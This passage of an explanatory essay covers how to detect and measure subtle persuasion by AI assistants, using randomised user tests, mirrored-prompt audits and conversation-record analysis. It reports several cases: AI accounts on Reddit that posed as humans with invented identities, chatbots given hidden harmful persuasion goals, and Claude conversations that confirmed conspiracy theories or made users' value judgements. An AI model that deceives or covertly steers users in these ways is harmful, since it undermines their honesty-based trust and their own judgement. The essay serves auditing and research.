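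Opinions and actions aren't entirely separate, though. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports experiments in which conversations with AI had sizable effects on political behaviour as well as attitudes. Here too, the researchers assigned people to the conversations.

### The missing evidence outside the laboratory

In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, the economist Karthik Tadepalli (2026) looked for the effects that should be visible by now if AI is so persuasive, and found very little. Campaigns in the 2026 American midterm elections spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans spent about 90 percent of this, yet polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. One campaign that used chatbots to text voters got replies from 1.7 percent of them, and only 10 to 20 percent of those who replied stayed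 engaged for an hour or more, or about two or three of every thousand voters texted.

Tadepalli also cites OpenAI's first report on foreign influence operations that used its models. None of the five operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread. Some had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. Tadepalli calls experiments "easy-mode persuasion" because participants volunteer their attention and treat the AI as a trustworthy source by default.

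*Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026), written for the research organisation Forethought, reaches a similar view. Linch places AI between the median person and the median professional at persuasion in a broad sense, which includes building relationships and attracting attention, and gives real-world impressions more weight than the experiments. Even the experiments with real consequences have involved small stakes. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found AI nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations, but Linch points out that the donations were fractions of a pound. Simon likewise thinks that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them.

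The essays make a good case that campaigns and propagandists struggle to reach strangers with AI, but their evidence is less informative about small effects. Election results have many causes, and a polling error of four points could easily hide an AI effect of half a point in the other direction. An AI-generated video is also a poor test of conversational persuasion. Not all the campaign chatbots were meant to persuade, either. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes them as mainly a way to hear from more voters.

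The essays are even less informative about assistants that people already use. A biased assistant doesn't need to attract strangers, and it leaves no public posts for investigators to count. If it made a million people like one brand of phone slightly more, nobody would see a sudden swing, and each buyer would have an ordinary explanation for the purchase. Detecting such an effect requires comparing similar people who used different versions of the assistant.

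### Tests on an assistant's real users

A company can make this comparison because it controls which version each user gets. A regulator would need the company's cooperation, or could recruit a panel and give it a custom chatbot, as Velez and colleagues did. There are four main designs.

| Design | What it needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Random versions with a later survey | Versions that differ in one respect, and a way to link survey answers to accounts | One group answers the survey less often, or users also rely on other assistants |
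| Held-back group | A random share of users who keep the old model for months | The new model differs in too many ways, or users leave because they miss its features |
| Staggered release | A random order of release across regions, with surveys before and after | Local news changes opinions in some regions, or people share replies across borders |
| Comparison by dose | Records of how often each user discussed the topic | People who discuss a topic differ from people who don't |

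The strongest design randomly assigns users to different versions of the assistant. For example, the garage's assistant could give everyone the same facts but sound surer about repair to half the users and surer about replacement to the other half. Two months later, all of them would receive a survey with a dozen questions about travel, food, phones and so on, including one about whether it is better to repair a ten-year-old car or replace it. The other questions hide the survey's purpose and serve as a check. If the two groups also differ on food, something other than the wording about cars is probably affecting their answers.

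Low response rates are a serious practical problem. Without a measure of earlier opinions, a test needs about 13,600 answers per group to detect a shift as small as 0.034 SD. If 5 percent of users answer the survey, the company needs about 270,000 users per group. Large companies can manage this, but a difference between the groups in who answers could easily produce a false effect of that size. For instance, if one version annoys people who prefer replacement, they may also ignore the survey. Offering a random subset of users a larger payment to respond shows whether reluctant users hold different opinions.

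A held-back group is better for measuring slow effects, such as those of repetition or growing trust, because the comparison can continue for a year. But companies often change a model's knowledge, tone and policies in the same update, and the comparison measures their combined effect. A third group that gets the new model with the old tone would help isolate the effect of tone. Companies also have to decide what to do if the new model fixes a safety problem, since they can't fairly withhold that fix from anyone for a year.

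In a staggered release, regions that get the new version late serve as a comparison for those that get it early. Suppose, with invented figures, that the average rating of repair rises from 50 to 54 in the early regions, and from 51 to 53 over the same months in the late ones:

estimated effect = (54 − 50) − (53 − 51) = 2 points

The subtraction removes lasting differences between the regions and any change that affects them all equally. It doesn't remove the effect of a rise in car prices that occurs only in the early regions. The number of regions therefore matters more than the number of users. With four regions, one local event can produce the whole result, even if a million people answer the survey. A regulator could also analyse an ordinary release this way, using its own surveys and the public release dates. But companies rarely choose the release order at random, and the countries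 that get a model first may already be changing in other ways.

Comparing people by dose, or how often they discussed a topic with an assistant, needs no experiment, but it does not by itself show that the assistant persuaded them. People who discussed car repairs five times may favor repair more than people who never did because those who own old cars and want to keep them are more likely to ask about repairs. Adjusting for age, income and previous opinions helps only with the differences researchers measured.

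Dose is much more useful within a randomised test. A user's first question about repairs comes before any reply about them, so users of both versions should ask it equally often. The tester can therefore compare only the users who asked it and still have similar groups. If one user in ten asks about repairs, the effect among those users is ten times the average effect, and the test needs only about a tenth as many users. The tester should count the first question rather than the number of messages, because a version that argues more may keep the conversation going for longer.

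Companies already compare versions of their products to see which ones people use more. But measuring whether a version changes people's opinions requires a kind of consent that ordinary product testing often lacks.

### The undisclosed experiment on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The users did not know they were in a study. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) reports that the researchers used 34 accounts to post more than 1,500 AI-written comments between November 2024 and March 2025. For each post, models wrote 16 candidate replies, another model chose the best one, and the system posted it after a random delay so that it would look human.

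Some comments were tailored to the person's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political views, which a model guessed from their earlier posts. The AI also invented identities for itself, including a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter (404 Media, *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*). Jaidka and Ahmed found claims to a personal identity in 43 percent of the 1,532 comments that Reddit allowed the moderators to release, and appeals to personal experience in 65 percent. These cues to the AI's credibility were also false claims, because it had no such experience.

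The researchers told the forum's moderators on 17 March 2025, after the experiment had ended, and the moderators told users on 26 April. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reported that the company was considering legal action. The university said the results would not be published. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reported that the university stood by its approval of the study but had warned the lead researcher.

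The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI comments, but said the subject was important enough to justify it. The moderators replied that people can study AI persuasion without experimenting on anyone who hasn't agreed to it. Linch also considers the study unethical, but argues that its unfairness makes it more realistic, because people who use AI to manipulate others won't ask permission either. Linch reports that the study's accounts ranked at about the 98th percentile of the forum's users for changing minds.

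That realism is less useful than it seems for studying everyday assistants. People post on this forum because they are willing to hear the other side, so the experiment largely skipped the receive step, as paid studies do. The released comments also don't identify the model or method behind each one, so other researchers can't separate the effect of the false identities from the effect of the arguments. Gilbert, Zimmer and Matias of the Coalition for Independent Technology Research condemn the experiment in *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*, but, as the title suggests, they want better experiments rather than fewer.

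### Consent that doesn't give away the hypothesis

Researchers have a reason not to explain everything in advance, because a consent form that names an assistant's lean could weaken its influence and make it look safer than it is. In the experiment behind *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), some participants saw a card before the chat that disclosed the chatbot's persuasive intent and exact instructions, which reduced persuasion. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, found that telling people ChatGPT was biased against their party reduced its effect by 28 percent. The effect of disclosure varies, however, and the open version of the conspiracy chat was not clearly less persuasive.

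The usual solution is to get consent for the procedure, withhold the hypothesis, and explain it afterwards. Wei and colleagues did this in the heart-rate study, with approval from an ethics committee. For an eight-week test of an assistant, a consent form could read:

> You will use an AI assistant and answer occasional surveys on various subjects. Different people will get different versions. Some versions may favour one side of an issue. We will explain the differences at the end, because knowing them now could change the results. You can leave at any time and ask us to delete your data.

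The third sentence is the hardest to decide on. It tells people what kind of risk they are accepting, which makes their consent more meaningful, but it may also make them more suspicious. That suspicion should be about equal in every group because the sentence doesn't say which version anyone has, so comparing detection and false-alarm rates remains fair. The influence may be weaker than in ordinary use, in which case the result is a cautious estimate.

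Companies can't rely on their terms of service for consent to measure influence. Users can't tell from a line permitting product testing that the company will measure changes in their opinions. Inviting users to join a research programme is more honest, although the people who join may trust the company more than other users do.

At the end of the study, participants should be told which version they had, which topics it tried to influence them on and what the case for the other side is, and they should be able to withdraw their data. As in the experiments with biased writing assistants, this may not undo the influence. It is safer to choose questions where being steered would do people little harm, and to randomly assign which side each participant's assistant favours.

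## Checking models and conversation records without new participants

Testing an assistant on its real users takes months, and the company may not allow it. An investigator can more quickly and cheaply examine the assistant's replies to see whether it uses a cue more for one side than the other, for instance by hedging its claims about replacement more than its claims about repair. The replies don't show whether this changed anyone's mind.

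### A mirrored-prompt audit, step by step

Mirrored prompts are pairs of questions that differ only in which side of an issue they concern. For the garage's assistant, one pair might be "Why should I repair my ten-year-old car instead of replacing it?" and "Why should I replace my ten-year-old car instead of repairing it?"

1. **Write the pairs.** Forty is a reasonable start, with different cars, budgets and kinds of request. Real users' questions are the best source, because a model may behave differently if it recognises a test.
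2. **Collect replies.** Ask each question ten times, always in a new conversation, because the replies vary. Use the finished product, since the bare model won't have the garage's instructions.
3. **Measure the cues.** Software can count words, hedges and loaded phrases such as "money pit". It should count only hedges on claims that support the side the user asked about. "A used car could perhaps be reliable" contains a hedge, but in a reply about repair it helps the case for repair. Raters can judge warmth from copies with the names of the options blanked out.
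4. **Compare the sides.** Average the ten replies to each question, then subtract one average from the other within each pair.

Forty pairs give 40 differences for each cue. The auditor tests whether their average is further from zero than chance would explain:

t = average difference ÷ (SD of the differences ÷ √number of pairs)

This formula uses the number of pairs, not the 800 replies, because ten replies to the same question resemble each other. Treating them as independent would make the result look more certain than it is.

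Here are some invented results. The p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if the assistant treated both sides alike.

| Cue | Repair | Replacement | SD of differences | t | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedges per 100 words | 1.1 | 1.8 | 1.2 | −3.7 | 0.0007 |
| Emphatic words per 100 words | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 2.5 | 0.016 |
| Loaded words per 100 words | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 2.1 | 0.042 |
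| Warmth, from 1 to 5 | 3.6 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 0.21 |
| Length in words | 211 | 205 | 40 | 0.9 | 0.35 |

Three cues pass the usual 5 percent test, but an auditor who tests many cues will find some differences by luck. With five unrelated cues and an even assistant, the chance of at least one false result is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 percent. The Holm correction lowers this chance to 5 percent or less. The auditor compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 ÷ 5 = 0.01, the next smallest with 0.05 ÷ 4 = 0.0125, and so on, stopping at the first failure. The hedges pass. The emphatic words fail because their p-value of 0.016 is more than 0.0125, and the loaded words, which come next, fail too. The auditor could still check both kinds of words on 40 new pairs.

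The assistant may hedge more about replacement because buying a used car really is riskier. To check this, the auditor can write two prompts with matching facts, one about a repair that costs $1,800 and should last two years, and the other about a used car with the same price and expected life. If the gap in hedging persists, those facts don't explain it, although the hedging may still reflect other facts about used cars that the prompt leaves out. Running the same prompts without the garage's instructions would show whether the instructions caused the gap.

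### Tests of political even-handedness

AI developers check for political bias with mirrored prompts, which make matching requests from opposing political sides. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, mostly from American politics. The prompts include requests for persuasive essays, stories and evaluations of evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the replies on whether both sides got equally deep, engaged and well-supported help, whether a reply acknowledged opposing views, and whether the model refused.

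On the main measure, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 percent, Grok 4 96, Claude Opus 4.1 95, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94, GPT-5 89 and Llama 4 Maverick 66. The comparison isn't quite even, because the Claude models, Grok and Llama had their developers' standing instructions, while Gemini and GPT-5 didn't. Anthropic found that such instructions can noticeably change the result. Businesses that build their own products on Claude don't have to keep it even-handed, so a developer's score doesn't show that a product built on its model is even-handed.

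A pair of replies can also score high when its cues are uneven. The grader gives a single judgement of the whole pair, and Anthropic deliberately avoided stricter matching of words because even balanced replies differ in wording. Two replies could therefore pass despite the gap in hedging from the car example. The result also depends on which grader is used. GPT-5 agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 92 percent of pairs, more than the 85 percent agreement among human graders in a similar exercise. But Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs that Claude failed, in which one side got a clearer and more persuasive answer. An auditor looking for cues needs to catch those pairs, so counting each cue separately is safer.

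Recent Claude models score higher on political even-handedness. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, calls the model slightly more even-handed on political prompts than Claude Opus 5. *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), an editorial on the machine-run news site The Stochastic Parrot, reports that in October Anthropic announced a score of 99 percent for its three Claude 5.5 models. The site could not find the number of pairs, the grader or the margin of error behind that score. In the site's own test, a judge from another developer passed two of the models on 34 to 36 of 36 pairs. A model with a true pass rate of about 90 percent could still pass all 36, so the test is too small to confirm the 99 percent score.

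OpenAI has its own test, and said in October 2025 that GPT-5 showed less political bias than any of its earlier models, according to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025). This is compatible with GPT-5's lower score in Anthropic's test, because a model can improve on its predecessors and still score below its rivals.

### Persuasion techniques that nobody asked for

Mirrored prompts reveal a lean only on the issues an auditor thought to include. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) searched more broadly for persuasive techniques in everyday conversations. They turned 40 Reddit posts about marketing, mental health, politics and general knowledge into opening questions, then simulated 6,000 conversations with five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. A model also played the user, in one of 15 styles such as arguing or venting. They instructed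 the assistant to persuade in some conversations and just to reply in the rest.

Without those instructions, 7,654 of 7,657 replies contained at least one of the 40 listed techniques. The researchers also labelled 372 popular Reddit comments on the same posts, and 63 percent contained at least one.

| Share containing the technique | Models, not told to persuade | Models told to persuade | Reddit comments |
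|---|---|---|---|
| Logical appeal | 69% | 77% | 23% |
| Framing | 34% | about 53% | about 5% |
| Prompting the user to reflect | about 21% | 4% | about 3% |

The mix of techniques varied considerably by topic. Encouragement appeared in 53 percent of replies about mental health, compared with 20 percent overall. GPT-5 used framing more than the other models did, and Qwen3 used more positive emotion. The user's style had little effect on the mix.

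The near-100 percent figure mostly reflects how broad the list of techniques is. "Logical appeal" covers any step-by-step explanation, so a model that explains why more people avoid gluten is counted as using a persuasive technique. Most of what the audit found would count as argument rather than peripheral cues. The audit also didn't record which side each technique favoured, so the figure isn't evidence of a lean. The results are mainly useful to an auditor for choosing which cues to check, such as framing in GPT-5 or encouragement in conversations about health.

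The labels are also rough. Two experts labelled 53 of the models' replies. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.85 over all labels but 0.60 when every technique counted equally, which suggests that they agreed less about rare techniques. Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the five models under test, then labelled everything else. Its precision against the experts was 58 percent, which normally means that neither expert had given about four in ten of its labels. Labelling errors matter little for the most common techniques, but they could account for small differences between models.

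Poungpeth and colleagues note that a reply can contain these techniques without being persuasive. For example, in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) had 835 people read texts on ten political issues. GPT-4's arguments were adapted to each reader but changed attitudes no more than a neutral text did. The experiment had about 167 people in each group, so it could have missed a modest effect.

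### Predicting how far people moved

If a model could read a conversation and predict how much it changed the user's mind, auditors would need far fewer participants. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark to test this. In the study, 1,035 people in the US and UK discussed an everyday question with GPT-4o for five to ten turns. Some versions had a hidden harmful goal, such as convincing people that paid mental health tools work better than free practices. Others had a hidden helpful goal or none. Participants rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

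The researchers first tried four published methods for detecting manipulation or rating persuasion. Scores for features such as specific tactics and truthfulness were almost unrelated to how much people changed their minds, with correlations between −0.05 and 0.04. A general persuasiveness rating did a little better, at 0.14. A manipulation detector could therefore miss an assistant that changes people's minds or flag one that doesn't.

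Four models then predicted each person's second rating from the conversation and the first rating. The correlation between predicted and actual change was 0.38 to 0.46. Adding the person's age, values and personality to the input didn't consistently improve the predictions.

This is only slightly better than guessing. GPT-4o had the highest correlation, and its typical error (the square root of the average squared error) was 20 points. Always predicting the average change would have given a typical error of about 22 points, the standard deviation of the actual changes. Some of the correlation may also come from the first rating alone, because people who start near one end of the scale have more room to move away from it. A fair test would compare the models with a simple formula that uses only the first rating.

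The models' average predictions were unreliable too. Beliefs rose by 3.3 points on average. Without the personal information, GPT-4o predicted 2.0, DeepSeek-V3.1 3.2, Gemini 2.0 Flash 5.5 and Llama 3.1 70B 6.1. These errors go in both directions, although according to the paper's abstract, models underestimate belief change. An auditor looking for a cue effect of one or two points would have trouble telling it from the predictor's bias. The benchmark also did not compare matched replies, so a model that predicts the effect of a whole conversation moderately well might still miss the effect of a few hedges.

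### Why an AI reader can't replace a human one

Unlike a predictor, a simulated user takes part in the conversation. The simplest kind is a language model prompted to play a person and report that person's beliefs. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* compares this kind with a more structured simulator, which stores a small network of connected beliefs, for example that short videos reduce attention spans and that social media make people stupid. Each claim in a message strengthens or weakens the relevant beliefs, the change spreads through the network, and a language model then writes the user's next reply.

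The study tested the simulators in several ways:

- **Resemblance to people:** GPT-5.4 rated how human each conversation looked, from 0 to 100. The structured simulator averaged 81, real people 80 and plain language models about 64.
- **Prediction of real people:** on a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.143 for the structured simulator and 0.145 for the plain models.
- **Reaction to empty messages:** a simple program kept repeating "This proposition is true", or "false", with the proposition attached. Plain models moved 8 to 10 points more on a 100-point scale than they did when GPT-5 argued with them. The structured simulator moved 7 points less.

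The 81 is the least useful result for an auditor, because it shows that another AI rated the conversations as convincing, not that people would change their minds in the same way. The two simulators' prediction errors are nearly identical. Both are slightly better than the error of 0.151 from using one real person to predict another with similar starting beliefs. This is a weak test, because individuals vary so much that even a prediction near the average can be more accurate than one based on a randomly chosen person.

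When six persuaders competed, the program that only repeated the proposition came first or second with the plain models and last with the structured simulator. An auditor who relied on plain models would therefore rank an assistant that says nothing useful among the most persuasive. But nobody tested these empty messages on people, and experiments by Jones and colleagues showed that people don't always ignore a bare assertion.

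Neither kind of simulator is a sound test of peripheral cues. The structured one doesn't attempt to model influence by the peripheral route. It includes users who respond mainly to logic, emotion or authority, but the researchers assigned these traits instead of estimating them from people. A language model playing a reader isn't in a hurry and doesn't get bored. It may also have learned from its training text that confident writing is supposed to persuade, and so respond as if persuaded. Something similar may have happened when conservatives simulated by o3-mini responded more favorably to edited news articles but real conservatives did not.

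Simulated users are still useful for rehearsing a study before participants see it. A rehearsal can show, for example, that a chatbot stops following its instructions in the sixth turn, or that a rewriting step changes the claims.

### Signs of displaced judgement in 1.5 million conversations

Conversation records show what happened between an assistant and its actual users. The largest analysis of such records, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), searched about 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025 for cases in which Claude might displace a user's own judgement. It distinguished three ways this can happen: users may come to believe something false, let the AI make their moral judgements, or hand over decisions that depend on their values. Claude Opus 4.5 rated the severity of each from none to severe, and the researchers checked its ratings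 against human labels.

According to Anthropic, which published a summary, the potential for severe distortion was rare:

| What the conversation could distort | Severe cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 1,300 | Claude confirms an elaborate conspiracy theory |
| Value judgements | 1 in 2,100 | Claude declares a user's partner "toxic" |
| Actions | 1 in 6,000 | Claude scripts messages to a romantic interest, which the user sends unchanged |

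Mild cases were much more common, at 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 for each type. Conversations about relationships and lifestyle had the highest rate of potential distortion, about 9.5 percent, while software development had almost none.

Among the conversations that users chose to rate, moderate and severe cases got more thumbs-up than average. Ratings fell below average when users seemed to have acted on Claude's value judgements or scripts, and some of these users wrote that they regretted it. But users who seemed to have adopted and acted on false beliefs still gave good ratings, so a company that relies on satisfaction scores is least likely to notice the users who are most misled. Moderate and severe cases became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers can't say why, and the kinds of people who leave ratings may have changed.

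These rates measure potential rather than actual harm. Claude Opus 4.5 was given one conversation at a time, with no information about what users believed before or did afterwards unless they mentioned it. There was also no comparison group, so some of these users might have reached the same beliefs without Claude. Estimates of rare events are especially sensitive to labelling errors. Severe distortions of reality were reported in 0.077 percent of conversations. If the classifier wrongly flagged just 0.05 percent of harmless conversations, about two-thirds of those cases would be false.

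The analysis also wasn't looking for covert persuasion. Most of the users were asking Claude what to do, and Claude mostly went along with them instead of pushing them in a direction of its own. This method would probably miss a slight lean, because the classifier judged each conversation on its own. To look for one, the auditor can take users' opening questions from the records, with permission and without personal details, write the mirror image of each, and give both to the assistant. Comparing real conversations about repairing a car with real conversations about replacing one wouldn't solve the problem, because the people and cars differ.

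### From uneven cues to tests on people

The audit should come first because it needs no new participants and shows which cues are worth testing. In the car example, warmth and length were about even for the two options, so the experiment can focus on hedging. The audit also shows how large a difference in hedging to test. The case for repair had 1.1 hedges per 100 words and the case for replacement had 1.8, which is about two and four hedges in 200 words. The tester can write replies that weigh both options, with two hedges on the claims for repair and four on those for replacement, and compare them with replies that make the same claims with three hedges for each option.

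A gap of two hedges may have too small an effect to detect. If it moved people by 1 point, the test would need about 6,900 people per group, as estimated earlier. It therefore makes sense to start with an exaggerated version that has no hedges on repair and six on replacement. If the effect grows in proportion to the gap, this version would move people by 3 points, and the test would need only about 770 people per group. Because that proportional growth is only a guess, a positive result would show that uneven hedging can steer people, but the tester would still need the larger test to measure the effect of the assistant's actual wording.

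Once a test with participants has shown that a cue persuades people, the auditor can check for that cue in each new version of the assistant using only the mirrored prompts. The auditor needs to recruit participants again only if the gap grows or a different cue becomes uneven.
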